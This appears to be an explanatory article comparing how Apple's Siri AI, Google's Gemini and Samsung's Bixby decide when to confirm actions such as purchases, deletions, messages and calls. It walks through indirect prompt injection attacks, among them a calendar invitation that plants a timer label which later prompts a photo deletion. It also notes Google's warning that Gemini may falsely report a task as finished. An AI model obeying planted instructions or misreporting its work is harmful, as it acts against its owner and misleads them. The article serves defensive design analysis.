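# When Phone Assistants Ask Before They Act: Confirmation and Permission Design at Apple, Google and Samsung

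## How phone assistants act, and what makes an action consequential

A phone assistant is software that takes a spoken or typed request and carries it out on the phone. Through the 2010s, most requests were short commands with one fixed meaning, such as setting an alarm, calling a contact or reading out the forecast. Newer assistants run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text that can interpret loosely worded requests and break them into steps. These assistants can search a mailbox for a booking, choose the right app for a request and operate it for the user. They can also message the wrong person or buy the wrong thing, so their makers have to decide when they should stop and ask.

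Apple's assistant is Siri, which Apple rebuilt in 2026 as Siri AI. Google's is Gemini, which runs on Android phones from many manufacturers. Samsung's Galaxy phones, which also run Android, carry both Gemini and Samsung's own assistant, Bixby. Bixby dates from 2017 and mostly deals with the phone's settings and Samsung's own apps. According to The New Indian Express' *Apple's new Siri AI*, Apple uses Google's Gemini models in the architecture behind Siri AI. Each company still sets its own rules for when its assistant asks before acting.

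### Three routes into an app

Suppose the owner says "book a ride to the airport". What happens next depends on how the assistant can reach the ride company.

The assistant can call an app action directly if the ride company's programmers have declared it. An app action is a named function with blanks to fill in, such as "request ride" with a pick-up point, a destination and a type of car. Apple's system for declaring these functions is App Intents, which the Apple engineer Michael Gorbach, quoted in Cassinelli's *App Intents Is The Foundation For Integrating Apps With Siri*, calls "a structured way to describe what your app can do". For common jobs such as sending a message, Apple also supplies schemas, which are templates that developers adopt and that include Apple's assessment of how risky the action is. The assistant matches the owner's words to the function and fills in the blanks.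 If a blank has two plausible answers, such as two airports, it can ask. Apple (2026), in a June session for developers, gave the example of contacts with similar names, where Siri may ask which one the owner means before it calls the app. The ride company's code then makes the booking and returns a result, and the owner may never see the app.

Android's counterpart is AppFunctions. In Google's example, the owner asks Gemini for pictures of the cat, Gemini calls the function that Samsung Gallery exposes, and the photos appear in the Gemini chat. The owner can then ask Gemini to text the photos to a friend, so a second request turns a harmless search into a message to someone else.

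The second route is a direct link between the assistant and the service, which Google calls Connected Apps. The owner connects the service to Gemini once. If the ride company is among the available services, Gemini then sends it the request over that link and shows the answer in the chat, without using an app screen. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* explains that Gemini uses this route in preference to working through the screen, and offers to connect a suitable service if the owner has not yet done so. Using the link can itself disclose information, since Google warns that Gemini can share information from the chat with Connected Apps.

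Where neither an app action nor a link exists, Gemini can fall back on screen automation, reading the app's screen and tapping it as a person would, without any work by the ride company. The owner holds down the power button and makes the request. Gemini may ask for missing details and then draw up a plan, which the owner reviews if needed. Gemini opens the ride app in what Google calls a virtual phone environment, a second screen that runs on the device in the background. It types in the airport and picks a car while the owner does something else. A notification tracks the progress, and the owner can watch live, stop the task or take over at any point. The owner has to confirm the ride as the last step. Google notes that if the owner abandons a shopping task at that stage, the items may stay in the cart.

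The routes differ most in the information the assistant has just before it acts. With an app action, it has a labelled request, and ordinary code can apply a rule based on the label, such as asking the user before running any function that spends money. The label is only as reliable as the developer's description of the function. With screen automation, there may be no label, and the model has to infer from the words and layout on the screen that a button places an order. Google acknowledges that Gemini may tap the wrong button, put the wrong quantity in the cart, complete a purchase without permission, or report a task as finished when it is not. The screen may also contain text from strangers, which a model can mistake for instructions, a problem known as indirect prompt injection.

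### Four tests for a consequential action

An action is consequential if it spends money, discloses information to others, destroys or changes data, or is hard to undo.

| Request | Spends money | Discloses something | Destroys or changes data | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a pizza | Yes | Yes: name, address and order go to the restaurant and courier | Barely: one more entry in the order history | Yes, once the kitchen has started |
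| Text a relative | Normally no | Yes, that is its purpose | No | Yes, once the relative has read it |
| Delete a photo | No | No | Yes | Not at first; after some weeks, yes |
| Set a timer | No | No | No | No |

The last column, difficulty of undoing, depends heavily on how the app works. Apple's Photos app keeps a deleted picture for 30 days before erasing it, which makes the deletion much less serious during that time. Apple's Messages app lets a sender withdraw a message for two minutes, which helps with a typo but hardly at all with a message to the wrong person, who may well have read it by then. An action can also be consequential only because it is hard to undo. An assistant that calls a sleeping relative at three in the morning spends no money, deletes nothing and reveals very little, but the call can't be undone.

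Similar requests can have different consequences. "Add milk to my grocery cart" doesn't spend money, but "order milk" does. Moving a private appointment changes only the user's calendar, while moving a lunch with six guests also notifies the guests.

Setting a timer meets none of the four tests. Dinner can burn if the timer never starts, but that is a reliability failure, and asking "shall I set the timer?" would not prevent it. Searching the owner's email to answer a question also meets none of the tests as long as the answer stays with the owner, but it is a less clear case because what the assistant reads can affect what it does next.

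Neither company publishes these four tests in this form, but the actions each treats as sensitive overlap with them. Apple told developers that confirmation matters most for actions with "meaningful side effects on your data, or the outside world", which covers money, disclosure and data but does not mention reversibility. Google's examples are finalising a transaction, sending a message to a driver, changing a delivery address, signing in and creating an account. Creating an account may cost nothing and destroy nothing, but it gives a company personal details, and the account can be a nuisance to close.

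### Permission, confirmation, hand-back and authentication

Makers have four devices for keeping the owner involved, and everyday speech tends to run them together as "asking". They do different jobs.

Permission is a standing grant that lets an assistant read certain data or use certain apps until the owner withdraws it. An owner who has set Gemini's screen automation to "Always allow" and asks it to add milk and eggs to a grocery cart may see no prompt. The phone is already unlocked and the owner taps nothing in the grocery app, so Gemini relies only on the earlier permission. That permission covers every later task of the same kind, including those the owner had not foreseen. Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

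Confirmation is a prompt that the user must accept just before the assistant acts. In one Apple example, Siri can ask for confirmation when it receives the request "Cancel my expedition next week" for a sample calendar app. If the user says yes, Siri cancels the event itself. Saying yes doesn't give Siri lasting permission or verify who is speaking.

In a hand-back, the assistant stops and the user performs the step. In the simplest case, an assistant that cannot operate a ride app opens it and leaves the booking to the user. It does not ask for permission, a yes-or-no confirmation or proof of identity. Gemini's version, "take control", differs because the user has already permitted screen automation for the task. Gemini may pause and ask the user to take over to enter a password or payment details, or to finalise a purchase.

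Authentication proves that the owner is present. If the owner asks the assistant on a locked phone to read out a private note, the assistant first asks for the phone to be unlocked. Once the owner unlocks it by looking at the camera, the assistant reads the note without asking anything else.

Each safeguard leaves a gap that another can fill. A face scan verifies who is there, but not whether that person wants to send this particular message. A confirmation approves one specific action, but anyone holding the unlocked phone can give it. With a hand-back, a person presses the final button, but the cart may still contain the assistant's mistakes.

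Product settings do not always fit these categories. Screen automation has three permission choices: "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". "Ask every time" is listed as a permission but works more like a confirmation, except that the owner agrees to the use of screen automation for the task before seeing the resulting order.

### What had reached users by December 2026

Google's screen automation arrived first. Android Authority's *Gemini on Galaxy S26 and Pixel 10 can finally control other apps* (2026) reported on 25 February, the day Samsung presented the Galaxy S26, that the feature was a beta for the S26 and Google's Pixel 10, in the United States and Korea only. It worked with a small set of apps, including DoorDash, in categories Google named as food delivery, groceries and ride-hailing.

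Four months later the limits were much the same. Google's help page on 27 June listed the Pixel 10, 10 Pro and 10 Pro XL and the Galaxy S26 series. Users had to be 18 or over, signed in with a personal account, and in the United States or Korea. The feature worked only in English. In Korea, only the S26 series qualified. Google was still releasing the feature gradually and had said it wanted to reach more users and manufacturers with Android 17, so the list may well have grown by December. App actions had spread more widely. Google said Gemini could already use them with calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several makers, while the Samsung Gallery link began on the S26.

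On Galaxy phones, the screen automation introduced with the S26 is a Gemini feature. Bixby is the older and more widespread of the two assistants, because Samsung has put it on its main phones since the S8.

Siri took longer. Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI on 8 June, opening it to developers for testing immediately and planning a public beta for later in the year. Apple's list of announcements gives 14 September as the public release date, alongside iOS 27, the new version of the iPhone's operating system. So users now have the main abilities shown in June, which are searching personal messages and mail, responding to what is on the screen, and acting inside apps.

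They have reached a limited group, however. iOS 27 runs on phones back to the iPhone 11, but the new Siri needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and at launch owners had to join a waitlist (MacRumors, *Reminder*, 2026). It worked only in English until 26 October, when Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish (AppleInsider, *Siri AI expands to five more languages*, 2026). It was not yet available in China at the September launch, while Apple dealt with regulatory requirements there (Engadget, *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate*).

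The European Union is the largest gap in Siri AI's availability. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the biggest platforms to open themselves to competitors. It argues that the law would force it to open the assistant to private data and other apps in ways that clash with its design. In a June statement, Apple (2026) said that it had no timeline for Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU and that the European Commission had rejected all its proposals. In early December, people in Spain could still use Siri AI in Spanish on a Mac but not on an iPhone, an iPad or an Apple Watch, according to Actualidad iPhone's *Siri AI*, a Spanish report.

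Siri is also still gaining abilities in other companies' apps. At launch it could send a WhatsApp message or play a book on Audible, while The New Indian Express listed Microsoft Outlook among the apps still to come. In early November Apple opened a preview that lets any developer design actions for Siri AI to perform. Apple's notice, reproduced in Tsai's *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (2026), mentions booking a reservation and placing an order. Both are consequential actions by any of the definitions above, but ordinary users did not yet have them. The preview runs on test versions of iOS 27.3, and Apple will accept finished apps from spring 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026). In late November Apple also still marked a Passwords app feature that replaces weak passwords on the owner's behalf as coming in a future software update.

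## How an assistant decides whether to ask first

Asking before every action would make an assistant slower than doing the job by hand, but if it never asked, it would eventually delete or send something against its owner's wishes. Apple and Google have their assistants ask before some actions, but they choose those actions differently. Apple has described a mechanism in Siri AI that assesses the risk of each action when the model chooses it. Google has published a list of steps at which Gemini should stop when it operates an app through the screen. Samsung has published neither for Bixby.

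### Apple's risk evaluation

Two Apple engineers explained the mechanism to developers in a June 2026 talk, Apple's *Secure your app*. Their example is Loose Leaf, an invented social network for tea drinkers, whose developers have declared an app action for deleting photos. When the owner asks Siri to delete a photo, the process runs like this:

1. The model reads the request, along with any extra material it has gathered, and picks the "delete photo" action. It also fills in the blanks, such as which photo.
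2. Before the app does anything, the system passes the choice to a component called Risk Evaluation. This component receives the action's risk metadata, a fixed record of the kind of harm the action can do.
3. Risk Evaluation also takes in the current state of the system and combines the two into an overall risk for this action at this moment.
4. If the overall risk is high, Siri asks the owner to confirm. If not, the action goes ahead without a question.
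5. If the owner accepts, the app deletes the photo. If the owner declines, the system never invokes the action, so the app's deletion code does not start.

After the model chooses an action, a separate component decides whether to ask the owner first. This order matters because Apple assumes that an attacker can fool the model. For example, an email might instruct the assistant to delete the owner's photos without telling the owner, and the model might choose to do so. The separate component can still ask the owner to confirm before anything is deleted.

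How much protection this gives depends on how Risk Evaluation works, which the engineers did not explain. They advised developers to start with deterministic protections, meaning rules that ordinary code enforces, because these are easier to audit. Risk Evaluation may be a set of such rules, or it may include a trained classifier, which would be harder to predict and which an attacker could also try to fool.

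Apple also did not promise a prompt for every dangerous action. The engineers said that the system is "more likely to trigger confirmations for high-risk tools". Replying in the Apple developer forum thread *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, a poster labeled "Frameworks Engineer", a title for Apple staff, wrote that Siri "may automatically confirm" actions with side effects, such as deletions. In context, this means that Siri may ask the owner to confirm, not that it may approve the action itself. A developer who wants a prompt every time therefore cannot rely on Siri to provide it.

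### How an action inherits its risk

Apple bases the risk metadata on an action's side effects, meaning whatever the action changes or sends besides returning an answer. The engineers gave three examples rather than a complete list. Deleting something stored on the device can count as high-risk. Sending data out can do damage if an attacker's instructions have reached the model. Updating content the owner shares with other people can also be risky.

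An app action gets the metadata automatically from the schema it adopts, so developers do not write it themselves. For example, Loose Leaf's delete function adopts the schema for deleting items from a photo library. Apple has marked that schema as destructive, so the function counts as destructive too. Schemas also set a default rule on unlocking the phone, which developers can make stricter but not weaker.

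Under this arrangement, developers cannot forget to flag a deletion, and those who dislike interrupting customers have no obvious way to understate the risk. This works only if the app does what its schema describes, and the engineers mentioned no check that compares the schema with the app's code. If a developer used the timer schema for a function that also uploaded the owner's calendar, the function would presumably get the timer's low risk rating.

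The metadata also describes only the type of action, so deleting one blurred screenshot and deleting every picture of a holiday both count as deletions. Apple's engineers described a user who wants to message their mother, but hidden instructions change the recipient to the attacker. The action is "send message" either way, so the fixed part of the risk is the same. Only the system state could make Risk Evaluation treat the two messages differently, and the engineers did not say whether that state includes the recipient or an amount of money. Unless it includes the recipient, the owner has to notice the wrong name in the prompt, if one appears.

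### Why even a timer may need a confirmation

Loose Leaf also has an action that sets a brewing timer, using Apple's schema for creating timers. Setting a timer meets none of the four tests for a consequential action, so a designer listing safe actions that never need a prompt would probably start with it.

The problem is the schema's optional text label for the timer, which the model may fill with words from anything it has read. Apple's engineers outlined the attack, which could go as follows with some details added.

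A stranger sends a phone's owner a calendar invitation whose notes tell the assistant to set a timer labeled "delete the photos from last weekend". When the owner asks Siri to find a free afternoon for a tea party, Siri reads the invitation along with the rest of the calendar. Siri's model follows the hidden instruction and sets the timer. No photos are deleted, and the owner may not notice anything.

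Later, the owner asks Siri which timers are running. Siri doesn't need to open the calendar for this new request, but it calls the action that lists timers, and the list includes the label containing the attacker's sentence. The request began with only the owner's words, but the model now receives the attacker's sentence again. It may mistake the sentence for an instruction and try to delete the photos.

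An attempt to delete the photos would go through its own Risk Evaluation, and deletion is among the actions most likely to trigger a prompt. An attacker could choose an action with a lower risk rating. The detour may also help the attacker because a system that becomes more careful after reading outside text would have reason to be careful during the calendar request, but a question about timers looks harmless.

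A fixed list cannot handle this case well. If timers are on the list of safe actions, anyone who can get text in front of the assistant can leave instructions on the phone. If they are on the list of actions that always need approval, the owner has to answer a question every time they set a timer. Apple's engineers concluded that skipping confirmation entirely for timers is unsafe, and said the system uses its current state to decide whether to ask in such in-between cases.

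They did not say what that state includes, but the example suggests that it covers whether the assistant has recently read text from an outside source. If so, Siri would normally respond to "set a timer for four minutes" without asking first, but might ask if it had just read a stranger's invitation. Apple has not confirmed this inference.

A prompt would help only if it showed the suspicious part. An owner who sees "Set a four-minute timer?" has no reason to refuse, but might refuse if the prompt displayed the label. Apple's engineers did not describe what the prompt contains.

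### Prompts that developers add themselves

Developers can also write their own confirmations, using a function that has existed since iOS 16, long before Siri AI. In its reference page, *requestConfirmation()*, Apple tells developers to call the function before any potentially destructive or unsafe work. The phone shows a prompt that the person can accept or cancel. If they accept, the app moves on to its next line of code. If they cancel, the function throws an error, which ends the action unless the developer has written code to catch the error and continue.

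The developer who started the forum thread on multi-step confirmations wanted people to be able to say "Siri, prune my stale database caches" and have Siri reply that this would delete 42 entries and ask whether to go ahead. The Frameworks Engineer recommended requestConfirmation() for actions that do not use a schema, and for any developer who wants an extra prompt. A developer's prompt can include the number of entries because the app can look it up in its own database. Siri's automatic check runs before the app's code starts, so it is unlikely to have that number. A developer can also write rules too specific for Apple's general mechanism, such as asking only when an order costs more than a certain sum.

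The weakness of requestConfirmation() is that the developer calls it from inside the method that carries out the action, so any code before the call has already run when the user sees the prompt. If an app deletes entries before asking for approval, refusing does not prevent the deletion. Refusing Siri's automatic prompt, however, stops the action before any of the app's code runs.

The two kinds of prompt partly compensate for each other, since Siri may ask when a developer has forgotten to, and a developer can require a prompt when Risk Evaluation has rated the action as low-risk. An unsigned reply in another forum thread, *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, describes the same division, in which the system triggers checks according to risk and developers configure their own for certain situations. Developers who build their own assistant inside an app have a separate checkpoint for this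 purpose.

Clarifying questions serve a different purpose, though they look much the same to the owner. In another June talk, Apple showed an invented music app, CosmoTunes, that sets timers for starting or stopping playback. If a timer is already running and the request doesn't include a label for the new one, the app asks the owner to name it so that the two don't get mixed up. In the attack on the tea app, the model has already supplied a label, so the app would never ask this kind of question.

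### Google's list for screen automation

Deciding whether to ask first is harder for Google's assistant when it uses screen automation, because a tap on a screen may not come with the label that an app action carries. Google has published rules for screen automation that apply at different stages of a task.

| Situation | What Gemini should do | How firmly Google puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task starts | Show its plan, which the owner can approve or correct by typing | "If needed" |
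| Sending a message in the app, or changing details such as a delivery address | Ask for confirmation, then carry out the step | "Aims to ask" |
| Entering a password or payment details, finalising a transaction, signing in, creating an account | Hand back to the owner ("take control") | "May pause" |
| A task that could be harmful, that falls outside the feature's purpose, or that may break Google's policy on prohibited uses | Refuse | Safeguards "designed to help it recognize" such tasks |
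| Throughout the task | Keep to the apps and actions that the task needs | "Designed to restrict" |

The plan review comes earliest and can catch a misunderstanding with little effort. If the owner wanted groceries sent to their mother's house and the plan gives their own address, they can fix it by typing a correction. The review cannot show problems that turn up later, such as a shop that has run out of milk. The owner also approves the plan before Gemini has read most of the text inside the app, and so before that text could change what Gemini does.

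Google does not explain why its assistant asks for confirmation at some steps and hands control back to the user at others, but secrecy accounts for part of the difference. Google tells users not to type passwords or card numbers into the chat, and to take control and enter them directly in the app if the task needs them. A yes-or-no prompt would not work for these steps because the app needs the password itself, not just the user's agreement. Secrecy does not explain why the user must also take over to finalise a transaction when the shop already has their card on file. Having the user press the last button makes an accidental purchase less likely.

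Google states only an intention when it says Gemini "aims to ask" before "certain actions", such as messaging a driver or changing an address. It does not promise that Gemini will recognise every message it is about to send, or that it will always ask when it does recognise one. The hand-back rule is no firmer, because Google says only that Gemini "may pause" at a payment step.

Google warns on its help page that hidden instructions in an app or document might lead Gemini to place an order without confirmation, change a delivery address or send messages. Confirmations and hand-backs are meant to cover these same steps. Google also says Gemini may make the opposite mistake and ask the owner to take over a step it could normally do itself. Both mistakes would be expected if the model judges each step from what is on the screen, but Google does not describe how Gemini decides.

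Google says that its safeguards do not guarantee protection against every risk and that monitoring the task is the most important protection. That advice is hard to reconcile with a feature that works in the background so that the owner can do something else.

Google's announcements sound more certain than its help page that Gemini will stop for confirmation. In May 2026, Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* said that all the owner has left to do is "the final confirmation". A companion post on security, Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, said that Gemini is "designed to require user confirmation" before it makes a purchase. The help page says that Gemini may pause at this point and hand control back to the owner. The three statements are consistent if Gemini does pause, but only the help page indicates that it might not.

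Google has also described the limit on apps in different ways. In its security post, it wrote that Gemini can reach only the apps the owner allows, "and not the rest of your device". On its help page, it makes the softer claim that Gemini is designed to keep to the apps relevant to the task. These may be two separate limits, one that the owner sets and one that Gemini applies for each task. In May, Google said that later in the year owners would be able to turn on automation for specific apps. In late June, the help page described a single setting for screen automation as a whole.

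An owner can learn more in advance from Google's list than from Apple's talk. The list leads a reader to expect Gemini to stop at a password field, for example, while iPhone owners have no equivalent list of when Siri will ask. Apple has shown that its check runs outside the model, which an attacker might fool. Google has not said whether a similar check runs between Gemini's decision to tap a button and the tap itself. Google's list also covers only screen automation. Connected Apps, which Gemini reaches over a direct link, have their own settings, so an owner can't assume that the same steps will bring the same prompts there.

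### Bixby's missing rule

Samsung had less need for such a rule until this year, because Bixby sorted each request into a category and ran a scenario that Samsung had prepared. In an April interview, Samsung (2026) explained that the new version, launched on 31 March, has a large language model at its core. Jisun Park, who heads the company's language AI team, said her team had turned Bixby's separate functions into units that the model can choose to call. The model can now combine several functions and make its own plan. Like Apple, Samsung must therefore decide what happens between the model choosing a function and the function running.

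Samsung has not published how Bixby decides whether to ask first. The interview does not mention confirmation, and neither does the product page, Samsung's *Bixby*, or its list of common questions. The examples in Samsung's publicity mostly show Bixby acting straight away. A February press release describes a user who complains that the screen times out while they are still looking at it, and Bixby "immediately turns on" the setting that prevents this. In the interview, Bixby turns on the phone's privacy display when a user asks to make the screen visible only to its owner.

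Acting at once is reasonable for settings like these, which the owner can see and reverse in seconds. But the product page also gives the example "text Jake that I'll arrive in 20 minutes", and a text to the wrong Jake is harder to undo. Samsung also promotes using Bixby to start a robot vacuum or an air conditioner from outside the house, where the owner cannot see the result. Samsung does not state whether Bixby reads a message back before sending it, or whether any request to a household device needs approval.

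Bixby may well ask in some of these cases even without a published rule, but for now owners can find out only by trying. Samsung could also remove a prompt in an update without breaking any public commitment.

### What Apple has left undisclosed, and what developers want

Apple has published how Siri decides whether to ask first, but its engineers did not say how high a risk has to be before Siri asks, how many levels of risk there are, which schema carries which rating, or which parts of the system state count. They gave no reason for leaving these out, though one possibility is that an attacker who knew the threshold could choose actions that fall just below it. Because there is no published rule to compare against, an outside researcher who finds that Siri deleted something without asking cannot tell whether that was a bug or intended.

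Developers have asked for more on Apple's forums, with little success. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, one of them put a series of questions, prompted partly by Apple's demonstration of the Passwords app changing credentials on a user's behalf. The developer wanted to know:

- whether an action can declare its own level of risk, and whether the system will respect it;
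- how an app can demand stronger proof of identity for a sensitive step;
- whether Apple supports a record of what Siri has done, so that an app can show it to the user;
- what happens when a task of several steps fails halfway.

An Apple staff member, labeled "DTS Engineer" on the forum, replied without answering the questions, explaining that the session was about a different framework and suggesting the main forums instead. Some of the answers are available elsewhere. The June talk covered requiring an unlocked phone, and developers who want a prompt can call requestConfirmation(). The talk did not describe a way for developers to declare a risk level, nor did it cover records or half-finished tasks.

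Another thread, *Does Siri AI work with app Intents that don't fit any Schemas?*, concerns apps whose functions match none of Apple's templates. A reply signed "Albert, WWDR", the initials of Apple's developer relations department, pointed to sample code for messaging, calendar, music and photo apps. When someone then asked whether developers could define their own schema, a poster without an Apple label said no and complained that the company was being coy about it.

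The engineers said in June that every app action has risk metadata, but the only source they described for it was the schema. An action that a developer designs from scratch has no schema, so Apple has no template from which to take the rating. The engineers did not explain in the talk whether Apple would rate such an action in some other way, rely on the developer's description, or treat it as risky by default.

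Two developers went further and proposed new mechanisms. The first request, *Enhancement*, came from a developer who has an interest in the idea because they ship ThumbGate, a tool that performs similar checks on AI coding agents. Before any action ran, the system would send its name, details and some hints about risk to a checkpoint, which would allow it, warn the user, refuse it or require confirmation. The phone would record each decision. By default, reading local data would go ahead with little interruption, while payments would always need confirmation. Owners could understand these defaults at a glance, unlike Apple's hidden ratings. But if the checkpoint relied on categories alone, it would repeat Apple's timer problem, because a timer with a poisoned label fits none of the proposed risk classes.

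The other request, *Pre-Effectuation Execution Finality for Siri and App Intents*, would separate permission to call an action from permission for that action to take effect. Siri could prepare a payment, but it would stay inactive until a protected check had approved the recipient, purpose and limits. If the check failed or the approval had expired, the payment would not go through. This would address the case where a message goes to an attacker instead of the owner's mother, since Apple's fixed metadata is the same for both messages. It would work only if the phone could independently determine whom the owner meant, and the proposal does not explain how it would do so. By September 2026 Apple had not replied to either request.

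## Sending messages and making calls

A message can do harm even when the owner did ask for one, because the assistant may get its details wrong.

### How a wanted message goes wrong

The message may reach the wrong person if the owner's contacts include two people called Sam, or a number that Sam no longer uses. Gemini can also find recipients outside the address book, so the owner may never have seen the number. Google's *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android* gives the example "text the nearest pizza place", which Gemini needs Google Maps to carry out.

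The words may be wrong because the assistant misheard them. mads158 (2024), in *Turn off automatic send*, a thread on Apple's user forum, described a woman whom Siri did not always understand, and whose messages had begun to go out before she could correct them. Newer assistants also write the words themselves. Apple's sample phrases for messaging apps include "Send a message to John asking what time the party starts", which leaves the wording to the assistant. Recipients can often recognise a misheard word as a mistake, but a fluent sentence based on a misunderstood request looks as if the owner meant it.

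The message may also go through the wrong app. By default, Gemini uses the app it last used to message the same contact. Siri can learn from messages the owner sends by hand, if the messaging app reports them to the system. Apple told developers that after someone has often messaged a contact in one app, Siri "might infer the right app to use". A wrong guess could send a private remark through the owner's work account. The choice of app also affects who handles the text. Google warns that messages created with the Gemini app lack end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. It adds that WhatsApp's privacy policy covers whatever Gemini sends through WhatsApp.

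Finally, the model may add private information to a message. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* lists "What's the door code Sarah texted me?" and "Write a quick response to this email" among the requests Siri AI can handle. If a courier emailed to ask how to get into the building, a helpful reply could include Sarah's code, which she had shared only with the phone's owner. Google says Gemini cannot read message histories in WhatsApp or the phone's texting app, so it has less to draw on. It can read messages that appear in notifications, through a separate connection called Device assistance.

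### Siri's steps before a message leaves

Apple has long given messaging apps a fixed order for handling a request from Siri, which it calls resolve, confirm and handle:

1. Siri passes the app the text and the recipients, who may be a group. The app matches the names to its own users and asks about anything unclear.
2. The app checks that its service is available and that it can send the message. It then returns the details for the owner to confirm.
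3. The app sends the message.

The second step has a misleading name. Apple's developer reference *confirm(intent:completion:)* describes a check that sending is possible, which an app can pass while holding the wrong recipient. Apple makes this method optional and tells developers that the details they return at this step should be virtually the same as those they return when sending. An app that follows this advice will not show the owner one message and send another.

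In the developer forum thread *Do we need to migrate SiriKit INIntent to AppIntent for Siri AI?*, an Apple engineer confirmed that Siri AI still accepts the older SiriKit messaging requests, but recommended adding the new schemas as well. Apple has separate schemas for drafting and sending a message, so a request to "draft a message to Sam" need not result in sending it.

With the new schemas, Siri works out more of the details itself, including which of several similarly named contacts the user means. Once it has all the details, it moves to what Apple calls the final step, confirmation, where it can use its risk evaluation to determine whether to ask the user. ArcTouch, which builds apps for other companies, gives a second-hand account of an Apple demonstration in which someone asks Siri to send a calendar event to John. Siri shows a card with a preview of the message and an option to change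 the contact. The card would let the user check the recipient, event and wording together.

Apple has advised developers on handling similar names, though it wrote the advice for apps that search old messages by sender. It recommends offering as few choices as possible and finding another approach if there are more than five. A short list is easier to follow, especially by ear, but it can leave out the right person. Apple also describes using the record of past messages to handle ambiguous names with fewer questions. Someone who writes to one Sam every day and another once a year would be spared many questions, but the yearly message would be the most likely to go to the wrong Sam.

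### The switches that let Siri send without asking

By default, Siri asks for confirmation before sending a message, but the owner can turn this off. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 lists the setting as Automatically Send Messages, under Settings > Siri > Responses. According to MacRumors, the setting dates to iOS 16 and exists because confirming every message becomes a nuisance in a long exchange when the phone is out of reach.

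A second switch, Reply Without Confirmation, covers replies to messages that Siri reads out through earphones. Apple's *Listen and respond to messages with AirPods* lists it under Settings > Notifications > Announce Notifications. The Apple Watch has its own version. Apple describes the two switches separately and does not explain how they interact, so an owner who wants to be asked every time should check both.

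Either switch replaces a confirmation with a standing permission, which may now cover more than it did in iOS 16, when the owner usually dictated the text and the main risk was a misheard word. If the same switch applies to Siri AI, it could also let Siri send text that the model wrote and the owner never saw. Apple says only that the options on this screen depend on the version of Siri, and does not explain whether Siri AI's risk evaluation can still trigger a prompt when automatic sending is on.

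### Gemini's missing promise for ordinary texts

Google explains how to connect Gemini to Google Messages and WhatsApp, which permissions Gemini needs, and what it cannot do, such as message a group through the texting app. Google does not mention any confirmation before Gemini sends a message, or a setting to require one.

Gemini may well show the message before sending it. Before Google released the WhatsApp connection, PhoneArena reported that it would offer a Send button and a Modify button that opens a draft in WhatsApp for editing. Android Authority described a working test in which Modify opened WhatsApp, and found that the Google Messages connection worked the same way. Both accounts describe unreleased software, and Google has not promised to keep the buttons. Some requests, unlike "Text Sam I'm running late", include a review anyway. If the owner has Gemini write a congratulations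 note, asks for a haiku instead and then says "send it", the text has already appeared in the chat.

Google's "aims to ask" commitment for screen automation does not cover WhatsApp, because WhatsApp is a Connected App and Google says screen automation won't work on those. Google has therefore described a confirmation for a message to a driver, but not for a WhatsApp message to a relative.

An owner who wants certainty can disconnect the messaging app in Gemini's settings. That removes the feature altogether, but Gemini can still access the phone's contacts if the Google app has permission to read them.

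### Bixby waits for a tap

After a request such as "text Jake", Bixby writes the message but "will not automatically send" it, according to Samsung's support page *Send text messages with Bixby Voice on your Galaxy phone*. The owner reviews the message and taps Send. If two contacts share a name, Bixby first asks which one to text, and the owner taps the right one.

This is the firmest rule for messages at any of the three makers, but it may be out of date. Samsung doesn't say which version of Bixby the rule applies to, and illustrates it with a Galaxy S25 Ultra, which is one generation older than the phones launched with the rebuilt Bixby in 2026. Samsung also warns that Bixby may not be able to send texts if Samsung Messages isn't the default texting app.

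The rule defeats part of the purpose of a voice assistant. Samsung recommends the feature to people who are "doing too many things at once", but they still have to look at the phone and touch it. In *How to get Bixby to read back the message I dictated*, an anonymous user posting as Android Central Question complained about having to check the screen, whereas their old phone had read texts aloud and asked whether to send them. This user had sent several wrong messages because Bixby misheard and, apparently, they did not always read the text before tapping Send. On Samsung's own forum, BiplabS23Ultra (2024) asked how to skip the Send screen so that the phone could text its location automatically, and got no reply. Each post is one user's unverified complaint.

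### Calls have no draft

Hanging up after two seconds still leaves a missed call on the other phone, so any check has to come before dialling.

Apple lists a switch for message confirmation in Siri's settings but none for calls. For people who cannot see the screen, hearing the contact's name as the call starts can be the only warning of a mistake. JustinKB (2025), in *Siri after iOS 18 update*, wrote that he is visually impaired and that Siri had stopped announcing the name. Another user replied that Apple had not disabled the feature, and it is unclear from the thread who was right. Siri can end a call by voice command only if the owner has already turned on a setting named Call Hangup, and everyone on the line will hear the command, according to the iOS 26 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide*.

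Google's *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android* says Gemini can call contacts, businesses and phone numbers "directly", and describes no confirmation. To find the right person, Gemini can use saved relationships, such as who "my sister" is, and the phone's call history if the owner allows it. For a business with several branches, Google's example shows the owner replying with a street name, so Gemini presumably asks which branch to call. Google tells people not to use Gemini to call emergency services, but its sample requests include "Can you call the nearest hospital", and an owner in a panic could easily miss the distinction.

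Vodafone's *Select Bixby settings on your Samsung Galaxy S26 Android 16* says that owners can call contacts by voice with Bixby but does not describe a prompt.

The table shows what the makers document. Where they describe no confirmation, the assistant may still ask.

| Action | Default | Setting that changes it | By voice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri: new message | Asks before sending | Automatically Send Messages | Reads the message back and asks |
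| Siri: reply to an announced message | Reads the reply back and asks | Reply Without Confirmation | Same as the default |
| Siri: call | No confirmation described | None described | Not described |
| Gemini: Google Messages or WhatsApp | No confirmation described | None described | Not described |
| Gemini: message during screen automation | "Aims to ask" | None for this prompt | Not described |
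| Gemini: call | No confirmation described | None described | Not described |
| Bixby: text | Shows the text and waits for a tap on Send | None described | The owner has to tap |
| Bixby: call | No confirmation described | None described | Not described |

### A message confirmed through earphones

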